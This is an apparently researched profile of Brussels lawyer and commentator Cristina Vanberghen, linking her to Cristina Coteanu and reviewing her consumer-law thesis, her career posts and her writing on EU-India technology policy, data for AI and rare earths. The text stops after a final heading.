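# Cristina Vanberghen: career, posts and route to writing on digital and AI policy

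## Legal training and early research on online consumer protection

Cristina Vanberghen is a Romanian-born lawyer and political commentator in Brussels who writes on digital policy, artificial intelligence and foreign affairs. Her profiles describe her as a senior expert at the European Commission, the EU's executive body, but the title does not specify her department or duties. Profiles also link her with Montreal and with the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate and research university near Florence. Earlier, she was a state secretary in Romania, a senior government post below minister.

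Her first research field was cyber consumer law, the rules that protect people who buy online. Most of the evidence for this period, as for the rest of her career, consists of CVs and the short biographical notes that accompany articles and profile pages. People usually supply these notes themselves, so they are good evidence of what someone claimed at a given date but weaker evidence for honours, ranks and the importance of a post.

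### The names Vanberghen and Coteanu

The documents on her early career give a different surname. In 2005, a lawyer named Cristina Coteanu received a doctorate from Leiden University and published a book on online consumer protection. Coteanu also served as a state secretary in the Romanian Ministry of Justice. No known biographical note gives both surnames, so it is an inference that Coteanu and Vanberghen are the same person.

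The evidence that Cristina Vanberghen and Cristina Coteanu are the same person is strong. *Dr Cristina Vanberghen*, a profile from the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law (ISAIL), describes Vanberghen as a French and Romanian national, a former secretary of state in Romania and a former director at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, with a doctorate in "cyber consumer law and unfair trading practices". The CV in Coteanu's Leiden thesis, *Cyber consumer law* (2005), lists the same two nationalities, the Romanian office and a directorship at Deloitte in Brussels. Coteanu's longer *Curriculum Vitae*, which the Romanian news site HotNews put online in 2014, includes the directorship at Ernst & Young. The most telling match is the description of the doctorate, which is almost identical to the title of Coteanu's 2005 book. ISAIL does not name the university, but it is very unlikely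 that two French-Romanian lawyers would share a first name, such an unusual doctorate, directorships at the same two firms and the same rank of office.

The degrees, publications and posts below rest on sources about Coteanu, and they hold for Vanberghen only if the inference does.

### Education

Coteanu studied law at Iași, in north-eastern Romania, then moved through four other countries. The dates here come from her 2014 CV, except the last, which comes from Leiden University.

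| Date | Institution | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Alexandru Ioan Cuza University, Iași | Law degree |
| 1994 | University of Nice Sophia Antipolis | Postgraduate diploma in international relations, including EU law |
| 1994–1996 | Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB), Institute of European Studies | *Licence* (LLM) in European law |
| 1996 | ULB, Faculty of Law | *Licence* (LLM) in international law |
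| 1997 | Solvay Business School, Brussels | Master's degree in public management |
| Undated | Queen Mary, University of London | Research studies, "upgraded to MPhil" |
| 2005 | Leiden University | Doctorate in law |

Her accounts agree on the institutions but differ on some details. She left Iași out of the CV in her thesis but included it in her 2014 CV, and her Romanian publisher, Humanitas, confirms the law degree on its author page, *Cristina Coteanu*. That CV gives her result at Iași as "summa cum laude", while Humanitas lists a diploma of merit. For Solvay, she claimed the "highest distinctions" in 2005 but "cum laude" in 2014. Humanitas also gives the lower honour, which makes it the safer version. She is the only source for her class rankings at ULB, third in European law and first in international law.

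Coteanu defended her doctoral thesis in Leiden University's Faculty of Law on 20 December 2005, according to the university's entry for the thesis. Romania Insider's *Romanian lawyer ranks first in Belgian party's list for European Parliament race* (2014) also places the doctorate at Leiden. Vasiliu (2014), reporting for the Bucharest magazine *Business Review*, credited it to Queen Mary, but Coteanu herself claimed only the MPhil stage there.

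The full title of the thesis is *Cyber Consumer Law: State of the Art and Perspectives*. H.J. van den Herik and Geraint Howells supervised it, and Humanitas published it as volume 101 of the Meijers-reeks, a Leiden law series. On the title pages, Coteanu also lists the research under SIKS, the Dutch research school for information and knowledge systems. That is unusual for a lawyer's thesis, but it suits this one because it has a chapter on software agents.

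Vanberghen's diploma thesis at Nice dealt with the legal integration of Central and Eastern Europe into the EU, and in the 1990s she wrote on cross-border insolvency and liability for nuclear accidents. Her first listed articles on consumers and the Internet, about electronic payment, date from the end of 2000.

### The argument of the thesis and the 2005 book

*Cyber Consumer Law and Unfair Trading Practices* (Coteanu, 2005), first published by Ashgate in London and now by Routledge, covers the same subjects as the thesis in nearly the same order. The argument in both works is that consumer law written for shops leaves people worse off online, even where it applies in full, and that closing this gap requires rules made for the electronic market and, eventually, an international convention.

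Coteanu wanted a broad definition of electronic commerce, one that includes the information a buyer sees before the sale and applies wherever payment and delivery happen. Lawyers can distinguish music or software delivered over the network from books or clothes shipped to the buyer. They could then leave shipped goods to ordinary national consumer law, since only the order was electronic. Coteanu distrusted the older law because people buying these goods would face the particular risks of the electronic market under principles that probably do not suit it.

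Her clearest example of one rule giving two levels of protection is advertising. A consumer who wants a court to stop an online advertisement has to prove it false, but technical faults make the evidence less clear, and the company may have disappeared before proceedings begin. The consumer therefore gets much less protection than the same right would give against a local shop.

Coteanu sees two failures of the electronic market behind such cases, unequal bargaining power and asymmetry of information (the seller knows more than the buyer). Standard contracts make bargaining power unequal because the trader writes the terms alone, imposes them on customers worldwide, presents them ambiguously on a web page or a disk, and leaves nothing open to negotiation. Much of this is also true of printed forms. Coteanu identifies the new element as the growing gap between what consumers know and the technology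 through which they receive the contract.

The usual legal answer to the second failure is to make sellers disclose who they are, what they sell and on what terms. Coteanu finds that the asymmetry persists before, during and after the sale despite disclosure rules in Europe and the United States, because consumers still meet vague or misleading information and goods that do not match their description. She adds that traders are also far better able than consumers to control information, which she calls the "dominance of technological information". More disclosure might narrow the gap in knowledge, but the trader still runs the website on which it appears. A summary of Coteanu's thesis for the Humanitas edition makes the stronger claim that consumers could not exercise real control at all with the technology then available.

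She is just as doubtful about online dispute resolution, in which a private provider settles complaints over the Internet. Consumers often lack the technical and legal knowledge to use it well, and some contracts make it compulsory. It shifts power from the trader to the provider but gives none to the consumer. She proposes, among other things, that consumer organisations should step in according to how much expertise the consumer has in the area, whatever the value of the claim.

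### A purchase by an electronic agent

An electronic agent is software that searches, negotiates or makes contracts for a buyer or seller. At first, it seems to solve the problem of standard contracts, since the buyer can program it with her own terms.

Suppose someone uses a software agent to buy a camera. She sets a top price and a delivery date, and instructs the agent to refuse any offer without a right of return. The agent compares sellers, bargains with one seller's software and concludes the contract without her having read any of the terms. The camera turns out to be faulty, and a clause in the contract caps the seller's liability at a trivial sum. If she had bought the camera through an ordinary web page, she could have argued that the seller imposed an unfair term on her. Now the seller can reply that her own software accepted the clause and that she was free to program it differently.

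Coteanu opens her chapter on agents by asking whether a consumer in that position can still plead unfairness. She argues that to foresee the liability clause and instruct the agent against it, the buyer of the camera would need knowledge and skills like those of a business purchaser, who often negotiates terms as a matter of course. She accepts that consumer sales may come to look somewhat more like sales between businesses, but denies that this would remove the imbalance, because agents bring their own risks. A malfunction or defect may cause the software to ignore the instruction about returns, and the programmer may have given only a limited warranty. Using an agent also does not make the buyer a regular customer. The buyer wants one attractive deal and no working relationship with the seller, so the seller presumably has little reason to make concessions.

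The argument is persuasive within its limits, though it was largely a forecast. Coteanu acknowledges that her area lacked case law and that she sometimes had to work from legislation and the industry's own codes. She counted the consumer's side of electronic agents, and a new definition of the term, among the original parts of the thesis. Her 2014 CV lists a 30-page work on the subject with van den Herik from 2007. Her articles on artificial intelligence came much later.

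### Fair trading as a general principle

Coteanu proposes a general principle of fair trading. A general prohibition covers unfair practices that nobody has yet thought of, while a legislator who bans practices one at a time will always be behind a medium that keeps producing new ones. She treats the principle as both a precaution against harm and a remedy after it occurs.

She wanted it at international level because national bodies handled advertising complaints under their own guidelines, and no international organisation specifically monitored advertising claims in the global market. A convention would connect the different legal systems through the shared principle without making them identical. In a passage she quotes in her 2014 CV, convergence concerns the substance of rules and their common role, and the rules need not agree in every detail.

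In the preface to the thesis, Coteanu recalls that in an early version of the idea she proposed a code of conduct for traders, by analogy with the codes of lawyers and doctors. A critic called the analogy "disturbing" in a research report, arguing that traders are not a profession and pursue profit within the rules of the marketplace. Coteanu took the EU's Directive on Unfair Commercial Practices, which prohibits such practices by law, as proof that she had been right. The directive supports her view that legislation was needed, but it does not seem to address the critic's objection to comparing traders with doctors and lawyers.

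The proposal's weak point is enforcement. A trader who vanishes before the case begins could do so just as easily under a convention, unless some authority could pursue him across borders. Coteanu discusses compliance, but she lists enforcement and jurisdiction among the topics she lacked the space to explore properly. She also concedes that existing law could more or less resolve some of the problems she describes, which is in tension with her claim that the electronic market needs its own legal framework.

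Early readers praised the book. T. Huydecoper, an advocate-general at the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, called its analysis "refreshingly practical". The warmest endorsement on the publisher's page, which refers to her reputation as "a scholar of distinction", carries less weight because it is by Howells, who edited the book series and supervised the thesis. Her CV also links the Ashgate book to a March 2003 award from the International Association of Consumer Law, but the book's copyright date is two years later, so the award must have gone to an earlier version of the work.

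### Legal practice and early posts

Coteanu did this research while also working. According to her 2014 CV, she worked at the European Parliament in 1995 and from 1996 to 2000 directed the work on Central and Eastern Europe at the Council of the Bars and Law Societies of the European Union, which represents national lawyers' organisations. She edited volumes there on the recognition of court judgments and on immigration and asylum. She spent three months of 1999 on secondment to the American Bar Association in Washington.

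Vanberghen joined the Brussels Bar in 2000, according to the CV in her thesis, and practised as an *avocat* (a lawyer entitled to argue cases in court) with the firm Philippe & Partners. Her 2014 CV gives 2001 as the date of her certificate to practise. The two dates may mark two steps of the same admission.

Her longest academic tie in these years was with ULB, where she had worked with the Institute of European Studies since 1997. She took part there in a study for the European Commission on property and liability law, and she lists a 2002 feasibility study on a consumer protection observatory for the Brussels region. By the end of 2005 she was also teaching European law on a Sorbonne master's programme and had worked on projects with Oxford and with the Academy of European Law in Florence.

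The evidence that Coteanu held a post at Stanford is weaker. In the author note to the Ashgate book, she announced that she would become a non-residential fellow of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society in summer 2004, but she did not mention the fellowship in her thesis CVs of December 2005 and 2014.

The same note lists her as a member of the European advisory board of the Public Interest Registry, the American non-profit that runs the .org domain. The thesis CV describes her membership in the past tense, while the 2014 CV lists it without dates. Vasiliu, writing in 2014, described her as a current member of the registry's "Executive Office" for Europe, a more senior-sounding title than any she had used herself.

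## Government office, consultancy, the European Commission and academic affiliations

From 2000, Coteanu combined practice at the Brussels Bar with posts in consultancy, government and university teaching. The table relies on sources about Coteanu and covers the period up to February 2014, when she wrote her longer CV.

| Dates | Employer | Title | Stated duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2000–2001 | Deloitte & Touche, Brussels | Director | None | Coteanu, thesis CV |
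| 2000–2004, and again by 2014 | Philippe & Partners, Brussels and Luxembourg | *Avocat* | Representing foreign ministries on programmes for EU structural funds | Coteanu, 2014 CV |
| 28 January to 2 May 2005 | Romanian Ministry of Justice | State secretary | European and international affairs | Vasiliu for the dates; Coteanu, thesis CV, for the duties |
| 2005–2006 | Romanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomat and deputy director | None | Coteanu, thesis CV; Coteanu, 2014 CV, for the end date |
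| 2006–2009 | Ernst & Young | Director | Regional cooperation programmes; helping ministries to manage EU funds | Coteanu, 2014 CV |
| By 2014 | ULB, Institute of European Studies | Professor; director of a master's programme and of the Bigwood Centre | Teaching European law | Coteanu, 2014 CV |

### Consultancy before 2005

Coteanu gives no dates for her time at Deloitte. In her thesis CV she places it before her Romanian office. In 2014 she left it out of her list of jobs, writing only that she had served from 2000 as a director for two of the "Big Four", the largest accounting and consulting groups. Humanitas lists an article by her on a proposed Community patent in a Deloitte newsletter of October 2000, and another on consumer law and the Internet in a Deloitte journal of November 2001, so she was probably at the firm in both years. She was also starting out at Philippe & Partners then,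 so the two posts seem to have overlapped.

A director at one of these firms is normally a senior employee who ranks just below the partners and doesn't sit on a company board. ISAIL gives no dates or duties for the two directorships, so it is easy to overrate them.

Her ties to the European Commission go back at least to 1996, when, according to Humanitas, its delegation in Romania published her report on the Europe agreements, the treaties that linked Central and Eastern European countries to the EU before they joined. In the thesis CV, Coteanu calls herself a former director with TeamEurope, which she describes as the Commission's panel of experts. She also lists articles from October, November and December 2000 in *Teamtime*, which she credits to the Commission. Serving on a panel of experts is different from working on the Commission's staff, and in 2014 she did not include TeamEurope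 among her jobs.

### State secretary and diplomat

Coteanu was state secretary at the Romanian Ministry of Justice for just over three months. Vasiliu is the only source for the exact dates. Her 2014 CV combines the justice and foreign ministries in a single entry for 2004 to 2006, so a reader could easily conclude that she held the higher post of state secretary for two years.

In her thesis CV of December 2005, Coteanu used the present tense for her work as a diplomat and deputy director at the foreign ministry, and the past tense for her appointment as state secretary. The foreign ministry post therefore came after the justice post, or at least outlasted it. She may also have worked at the foreign ministry earlier, since she dates her time in the Romanian administration from 2004, when her first period at Philippe & Partners ended.

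Her 2014 CV upgrades two of her titles slightly, from deputy director, as she had it in 2005, to "Director", and from state secretary to "Minister Secretary of State". The 2005 title is safer for the foreign ministry post because she wrote it while she held that post. ISAIL's "Secretary of State" is a fair translation of the Romanian title, but it may mislead American readers because the US secretary of state runs the foreign ministry.

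At the justice ministry she was in charge of European and international affairs, and she stresses that she did not belong to a party when she took the post. The job was sensitive at the time because court reform was among the main conditions for Romania's entry to the EU. Romania signed its accession treaty on 25 April 2005, a week before she left. None of the accounts of her career describes any decision or reform she was responsible for, or explains why she left so soon.

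Vasiliu adds that, while working for the Romanian government, Coteanu represented Luxembourg's foreign minister in a project on justice reform in Turkey. It would be odd for a Romanian official to represent another country's minister. The project was more likely part of her law practice in Luxembourg and Brussels, which she herself connects with work for foreign ministries.

### Ernst & Young and the return to Brussels

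Coteanu moved to Ernst & Young in 2006 and stayed until 2009. She says she promoted regional cooperation programmes on economic or legal questions there, and helped "line ministries", those that run particular areas such as transport or agriculture, to build up the laws and staff they needed to manage and control EU money. She does not name the countries. The work follows naturally from her time in government, since a ministry in a new or future member state has to show that it can account for EU funds before it can spend them.

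By 2014 she was back at Philippe & Partners and was also a professor at ULB's Institute of European Studies, where she directed the master's programme in European studies and the Bigwood Centre, which worked on consumer protection. She also lists expert work for the European Parliament in 2011 and 2013 on internal market and consumer protection impact assessments, which study a proposed law's likely effects.

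Several other entries in the Coteanu CV of 2014 look like places on rosters. She lists membership of the arbitration and mediation centre of the World Intellectual Property Organization from 2004, and of a court of conciliation and arbitration within the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe from 2005. Such bodies keep lists of qualified people from whom the parties to a dispute may choose, and someone can stay on a list for years without hearing a case. For the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, she calls herself a "member on the list of the scientific committee" for 2013 to 2018, which suggests a reserve list more than a seat on the committee.

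### Two candidacies, 2013 and 2014

In 2013, Coteanu sought to become Romania's judge at the European Court of Human Rights. Each country proposes three candidates for its seat, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe elects one. Seven people competed for Romania's three nominations, according to Romania Insider, and Coteanu did not receive one.

Romania Insider also calls her an expert of the "European Council" on judicial reform in Eastern Europe. This is probably a slip for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg to which the court belongs, since Coteanu mentions projects for it. The European Council is a separate body that brings together the heads of state or government of the EU countries.

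After a press conference on 31 January 2014, Belgian media reported that Coteanu would stand for the European Parliament as a candidate of the Fédéralistes démocrates francophones (FDF), a small party that defends the interests of French speakers in Belgium. She was first on its list, so she had the best chance of any FDF candidate of entering the parliament if the party won a seat. The FDF had two members in the Belgian parliament at the time and none in the European Parliament, and it won no seat in the May election.

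Vasiliu says her French citizenship made her eligible to stand. Her Romanian citizenship would have been enough, because any EU citizen living in Belgium can stand there in a European election, and Romania had been in the EU since 2007. Her CV from that February lists her nationality only as Romanian, although she had described herself as French and Romanian in 2005.

### The post at the European Commission

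Sources from 2021 onwards call her Vanberghen, and most list her Commission post first. They agree on her title there, senior expert, but give no department, start date or duties.

If Coteanu and Vanberghen are the same person, she joined the Commission at some point in the ten years after the FDF campaign. In February 2014, Coteanu listed no staff post there. *Cristina Vanberghen*, a first-person profile on ZN Consulting's website that includes her tweets from 2021, describes her as a "professor, senior advisor" without naming an employer. The byline of Vanberghen's *Europe and India*, an article for the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, names the Commission. Events mentioned on the article's page place it between the autumn of 2023 and the spring of 2024.

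The 2021 profile does not show whether Vanberghen already worked for an EU institution. In it she writes that she is "not paid to think European", which taken literally would mean that she did not. But she is explaining why she defends Europe on Twitter, and an official could also say that nobody pays her for her convictions. Its omission of her employer proves little, since officials often leave this out when they write in a personal capacity.

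The title also leaves her status at the Commission unclear. The Commission employs permanent officials and temporary staff, borrows specialists from national governments for a few years, and pays outsiders to advise it or assess projects. People in any of these groups may call themselves experts. A permanent official has a grade and a place in a department, while an outside adviser may work for the Commission only a few days a year, so her status greatly affects how much influence readers can infer from the byline.

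It is hard to identify her department from her articles, because they cover many subjects and she writes as a commentator. In *Europe and India* she speaks "as a European citizen". In China Observers' *Rare Earths*, she criticises the EU's plan to phase out cars with combustion engines by 2035, which seems unlikely to be the work of the department in charge of that plan.

The Directorate-General for Environment is the only Commission department named in connection with her career. In the 2014 CV, Coteanu places a network of judges "within" it from 2009 and lists a 100-page compendium for training European judges in environmental law, which the Commission published in 2010. These entries show that she worked with the department while she was a lawyer and an academic, but not that she joined it later.

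Her latest known byline with the Commission title is on the article on rare earths from the summer of 2025. She may well still hold the post in late 2026, but there is no confirmation from this year.

### Academic ties in Florence, Montreal and Stanford

Vanberghen uses the title of professor in most of her profiles, where it is listed with three institutions outside Brussels. The terms for her relationship to these institutions vary, and they differ in meaning more than their wording suggests.

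A chair is an established professorship. Its holder is normally a salaried member of the university who teaches, supervises students and has a say in running the department, and the appointment usually lasts until retirement. A fellowship is a looser arrangement that often runs for a fixed term, may be unpaid, and may involve only a research project or a few lectures. An affiliation means only that some link exists, and a university may give the status to someone whose main job is elsewhere.

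Stanford Law School's Center for Internet & Society lists people with all three kinds of tie on its *People* page. Its director, Barbara van Schewick, holds a named chair as the M. Elizabeth Magill Professor of Law. The page also lists about sixty affiliates, almost all either non-residential fellows, who work elsewhere, or affiliate scholars.

Neither Vanberghen nor Coteanu is on the centre's July 2026 list of affiliates, though Vanberghen's Bluesky profile still named the centre in 2025. The simplest explanation is that the fellowship Coteanu announced for 2004 ended long ago and the line stayed in the profile, but the tie may instead have lapsed between 2025 and July 2026. The profile strengthens the case that Vanberghen and Coteanu are one person, because it gives Vanberghen the same unusual connection that Coteanu had claimed two decades earlier.

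The byline of *Europe and India* gives Vanberghen's EUI title as "Professor (Fellow)", although at least one part of the institute treats these as separate ranks. The Florence School of Transnational Governance, the EUI's school for public policy, counts eleven full-time professors and twenty-four adjunct professors, who usually teach part-time, separately from its twenty Policy Leader Fellows in *Relive the 2024-2025 academic year in 10 steps*. The EUI also has four academic departments and a large research centre, and the byline does not specify where in the institute she belongs. The most natural reading is that she is a fellow there and uses a professor's title that she gained elsewhere, perhaps at ULB.

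The same byline lists her as a member of McGill University's Centre for Intellectual Property Policy in Montreal. (The printed text has "Florence Member at McGill", but "Florence" evidently belongs with the EUI.) Research centres use "member" both for the university's own professors and for outsiders interested in the subject. In 2014, Coteanu also listed herself as a member of eLaw, Leiden University's centre for law and the information society.

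By the summer of 2025, China Observers described her only as "affiliated with" the EUI and McGill, without mentioning the fellowship or naming the McGill centre. An editor may have shortened the note, or the fellowship may have ended. All of these descriptions come from bylines, and there is no known confirmation from the EUI or McGill. On this evidence, "affiliated" is the most that can safely be said, and calling her a professor at the EUI would be wrong.

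### The ISAIL advisory council

The Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law lists Vanberghen as a "Distinguished Expert" on its advisory council. Advisory council members do not normally manage an organisation, so this is an honorary role rather than a job.

ISAIL gives no date for her appointment. The profile mentions lectures on the EU–India digital partnership that she gave as part of India's G20 presidency, which ended in November 2023, and an article on the same partnership and *Aatmanirbhar Bharat*, the Indian government's economic self-reliance programme. These probably explain why an Indian society wanted her. The profile's heading, "Professor and Senior Expert" followed by "European Commission", can give the impression that she is a professor at the Commission, which has no professors.

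### Networks and local projects

The claims that Vanberghen founded anything all come from the 2014 CV, in which Coteanu lists two professional networks. One, at ULB's Institute of European Studies, dealt with consumer protection and food law and brought together 40 universities from the EU, the United States and Australia. The other was the network of supreme court judges linked to the Directorate-General for Environment. Vanberghen's recent profiles do not present her as the founder or head of any organisation.

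She names neither network, and the CV doesn't indicate that either had its own legal status, staff or budget. The 2010 compendium for judges lends some support to the second, but the only evidence for the first is her own account. The Bigwood Centre was a more formal body, but she claims only to have directed it, and it already existed in 2003, the year she gives for a research project meant to keep its activities going.

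Coteanu also started a project for a community garden, the Royal Garden of Donderberg, on four hectares near the European School in Laeken, Brussels. More than 250 families signed a petition for it, and the Brussels region selected it for a programme on sustainable neighbourhoods. Seven years later, in May 2021, Vanberghen was campaigning on Twitter to save Donderberg and proposed promoting it for garden tourism. This shared interest in so small a place is further evidence that Coteanu and Vanberghen are the same person.

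## How she came to write on digital and AI policy, and what she argues

The Donderberg campaign was a small part of a Twitter account that Vanberghen used mainly to explain the EU. She later wrote signed articles with proposals for governments. Three of them set out her views on technology and the resources it needs: one on India for Friends of Europe, one on data for The Conversation (a website where academics write for the general public), and one on rare earths for China Observers.

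### Explaining Europe on Twitter

In her 2021 profile for ZN Consulting, a digital communications agency in Brussels, Vanberghen said she tweeted mainly about EU and international politics and legal affairs, on subjects including agriculture, migration, defence and artificial intelligence. She wanted to show the positive side of EU policies and counter populist attitudes towards Europe with practical evidence. She argued that Europe needs to be loved and that people must understand it before they can love it, so somebody has to explain it every day. She hoped that citizens who understood the EU would participate in it more and so improve it.

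She did this with humour and personal detail. In one tweet she said she takes selfies with cows to raise awareness of animal protection, then repeated an EU commissioner's statement that farmers who protect animals would receive more money. For Europe Day in 2021 she wrote from Cabo da Roca in Portugal, the western tip of the continent, about European identity and the EU's role in human rights and peace. She says the pandemic made her more willing to give direct opinions, which surprised her.

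Her list of subjects includes AI, but none of the tweets she chose as examples is about it. They are about the cows, Europe Day, Donderberg, the return of the United States to the Paris climate agreement and the value of teamwork in innovation. In 2021 technology was apparently one of her many interests. Her article on India, from late 2023 or early 2024, discusses it much more. ISAIL says she has also published on cybersecurity and on Russia's cyberwar in Ukraine but gives no dates, so some of that work may be earlier.

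Vanberghen says only that her tweeting draws on her "academic, legal, and diplomatic background". ISAIL credits her time as a secretary of state in Romania with giving her a first-hand understanding of political change and of new challenges such as cybersecurity and AI. The claim about AI is hard to accept because, if she is Coteanu, she held the office only briefly, in 2005. The research on online consumer protection would be a more natural starting point, particularly the doctoral thesis, which has a chapter on electronic agents, but she does not name it as one.

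### The EUinfluencer label

Vanberghen also describes herself as "EUinfluencer 2019-2024". The label appears to refer to ZN Consulting's ranking of prominent Twitter accounts on EU affairs, which would explain why a communications agency published a profile of how she tweets.

The profile doesn't give her position in the ranking or the ranking's method. Such rankings usually draw on how many people in a chosen group follow an account and how often they repost or reply to its posts, so they measure attention. Someone can get attention from Brussels officials and journalists without changing a policy or knowing a subject well. Vanberghen mentions that she follows people back, which tends to increase an account's following whatever the quality of its posts.

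The dates are also ambiguous. They could mean that she made the list every year from 2019 to 2024, or only in 2019 and 2024. Either way, the label is evidence of her visibility in online discussion of the EU, but not of her standing as an expert on AI.

### Eight recommendations on India

In her article on India, Vanberghen argues that the EU and India should use technology and trade to become less dependent on unreliable suppliers. She writes that the pandemic and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had exposed the risks of such dependence. She expects the EU to encourage India to buy fewer arms from Russia, and both sides to consider how to reduce their exposure to China. By her figures, trade between them had already reached $100 billion in 2021, and EU investment in India had passed $80 billion.

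Her main instrument is the EU–India Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and officials. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Prime Minister Narendra Modi set it up in 2022, according to the European Commission's *EU and India discuss progress on shared digital priorities*. Vanberghen makes eight recommendations:

- Turn the council into a regular dialogue on digital autonomy, broadly the ability to choose and run technology without relying on one foreign supplier, and apply shared democratic principles there.
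- Set up a system for sharing information about disinformation and foreign digital interference.
- Strengthen partnerships between digital industries through cooperation agreements and joint ventures.
- Identify strategic sectors for industrial cooperation, including AI, smart medical products, and data and cyber security.
- Remove obstacles to joint research by semiconductor companies, with investment in shared chip factories and in open hardware, whose designs others may use and adapt.
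- Use digital identity systems that work with each other, learning from India's Aadhaar.
- Cooperate more closely on quantum research, drones, space, aerospace materials, chips and critical minerals.
- Use the planned agreements on free trade, investment and geographical indications (protected regional product names) to tie the two economies together more deeply than ordinary trade does.

The list is broad, and Vanberghen does not rank the items, estimate their costs or say who should pay. These omissions matter most for the chip factories, because a modern one costs billions of euros, and two governments that share the cost also have to agree where to build it and who gets the chips in a shortage.

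She is more specific about what Europe could learn from India. One of her examples is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the Indian system for instant transfers between bank accounts by phone. She overstates France's role when she writes of its "adoption" of UPI. The French arrangement mainly lets Indian visitors pay at certain shops and attractions, and French banks still use their own systems.

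Aadhaar, which gives each resident of India a number linked to fingerprints and iris scans, is a harder example. Banks and public offices can use it to check who someone is. People without other papers can now prove their identity much more easily, but the system has also led to years of litigation over privacy. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld it but restricted its use by private companies. EU law treats biometric data as especially sensitive, so a European government could not simply copy the Indian model, a problem Vanberghen does not discuss.

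She writes that Europe "must not preach" to India and has no legitimacy to do so, given India's history with the West. This is slightly at odds with her wish that the council should put democratic principles into practice. Her answer seems to be that Europe and India share these principles, so neither would be imposing them on the other. That answer is less helpful when the two sides interpret the principles differently, for example on state access to personal data.

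### What the EU and India did next

The council took up several of the same subjects at its second meeting, in New Delhi in early 2025. The two sides agreed that the European AI Office, which oversees the most general AI models for the Commission, would cooperate more closely with the India AI Mission, the Indian government's programme for developing AI. The European Commission's *Key outcomes of the second EU-India Trade and Technology Council* mentions work on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and joint projects on tools for ethical AI. The two sides also confirmed funding for GANANA, a project on high-performance computing.

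The results on chips and digital identity were narrower than her proposals. siliconindia's *EU and India's Strategic Partnership Progresses* reports that the EU and India agreed to explore joint research in chip design, which needs far less capital than the shared factories she had suggested. They also stressed the need to recognise each other's electronic signatures. Recognition would let a company in Pune sign a contract electronically that a court in Lyon would accept, but it would not connect the two identity systems.

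The signature plan led to a formal arrangement in January 2026. Negotiators also concluded the free trade agreement by then or soon afterwards, according to *EU and India Host First Tech Business Forum in New Delhi*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The trade agreement is the clearest case of something she urged that then happened, although concluding it does not by itself bring it into force.

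The council's work now also covers a wide range of fields, much like her list. *Full-stack ahead*, from ECDPM, a European think tank on international cooperation, describes a working group that considers the whole chain from critical minerals through chips and AI to the rules for data and online platforms. The practical effect is less certain. Before the 2026 agreements, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Tapping into the Momentum* (2025) called the move from intent to impact "a work in progress".

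Vanberghen's proposals were close to official thinking, as one might expect from someone with a Commission post, but the overlap does not make her the source of these policies. When she wrote, the council already existed and the trade talks were under way, and AI and chips were obvious subjects for a council on technology.

### Data before algorithms

In May 2025 Vanberghen and E. Richard Gold, a law professor at McGill University, published an article in The Conversation arguing that progress in AI depends more on the quality of data and access to it than on clever algorithms. They asked the G7 group of large industrial democracies for common standards for datasets, trusted data hubs and legal coordination between countries. Vanberghen probably came to work with Gold through her tie to McGill's intellectual property centre.

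The article refers to a recent study, probably *AI drug development's data problem*, an editorial that Gold and Robert Cook-Deegan had published in *Science* the month before (Gold and Cook-Deegan, 2025). In it, they called for public investment in open, standardised datasets for drug discovery, managed by trusted and independent organisations. Two of the three requests to the G7, for standards and for hubs, closely match this proposal. The argument about data therefore seems to have begun with Gold, and it would be wrong to present it as a finding of Vanberghen's research.

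Drug discovery shows why lawyers would care about the format of a dataset. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on past experiments to predict which molecules will attach to a protein involved in a disease. If ten laboratories have measured the same thing in different ways and published only their successes, the model will learn from a distorted record, and a better algorithm cannot supply the missing failures. Common standards would make the results comparable, and a hub would give researchers one place to find them. Legal coordination would help where privacy or intellectual property rules allow the data to be used in one country but forbid it in another.

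Gold and Cook-Deegan point to two precedents, the Human Genome Project and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The archive is a strong example because Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins with an accuracy that biologists had failed to reach for decades. The example also counts against ranking data above algorithms. AlphaFold needed good data, but rival groups had access to the same archive, and it far outperformed them in 2020 largely because its designers had found a better method.

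Open data also fits imperfectly with the wish for autonomy in her article on India. An independent manager can stop one company from closing off a dataset, but a large American or Chinese firm, with its greater computing power, may well gain more from the open files than a small European laboratory. A government that wants to be less dependent would have to pay for computers and skilled staff as well as data.

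### The G7's different priority

The G7 was a sensible body to ask. The G7 Research Group (2025), which tracks G7 summits from the University of Toronto, argued that AI governance at the highest level depended on the G7 and on Canada's leadership of it. Only five of the 195 commitments the larger G20 had made at its summit were on AI. Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025 and hosted the leaders' summit at Kananaskis, Alberta, a month after the article appeared.

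The leaders' statement on "AI for prosperity" instead emphasised getting more people and organisations to use AI, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Canada wants to be the world's government AI lab*. Canada was to lead a programme on AI in public services, with open-source tools that other countries could use. This seems to be the closest the summit came to the article's requests, but it is not very close, because a ministry that borrows another government's software still has to find its own data, in whatever format its departments keep it.

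The law firm MLT Aikins' *G7 Leaders Reaffirm Support For Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) called the summit's statement "strong" and "unified". But Shamir and Khullar's *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025) objected that the leaders had mostly left out the governance of the most advanced models, although the G7 had earlier produced a voluntary code for the companies that build them. Their complaint is about safety more than datasets, but it points to the same preference for adoption over common rules. The G7's industry and digital ministers were due to discuss AI again in Montreal that December, with industrial competitiveness among their priorities.

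### Rare earths

In an article for China Observers in the summer of 2025, Vanberghen applied her concern about dependence to the metals used in electric cars. She writes that China has over 80 per cent of the rare earth supply chain and that its real advantage is in refining, so new mines in Sweden or Greenland would not end Europe's dependence if the ore still had to go to China for processing. She recommends recycling, European refineries and motors without rare earth magnets, along with hydrogen and synthetic fuels, but concedes that the fuels are expensive and take a lot of energy to make.

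In her Twitter years she set out to explain the positive side of EU policies, but in this article she accuses Europe of "pursuing decarbonization without de-risking". She misdates China's restrictions on magnet exports, placing them in 2024 as a reply to President Trump's tariffs. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the restrictions followed that April.

### What "human-centered" means in her writing

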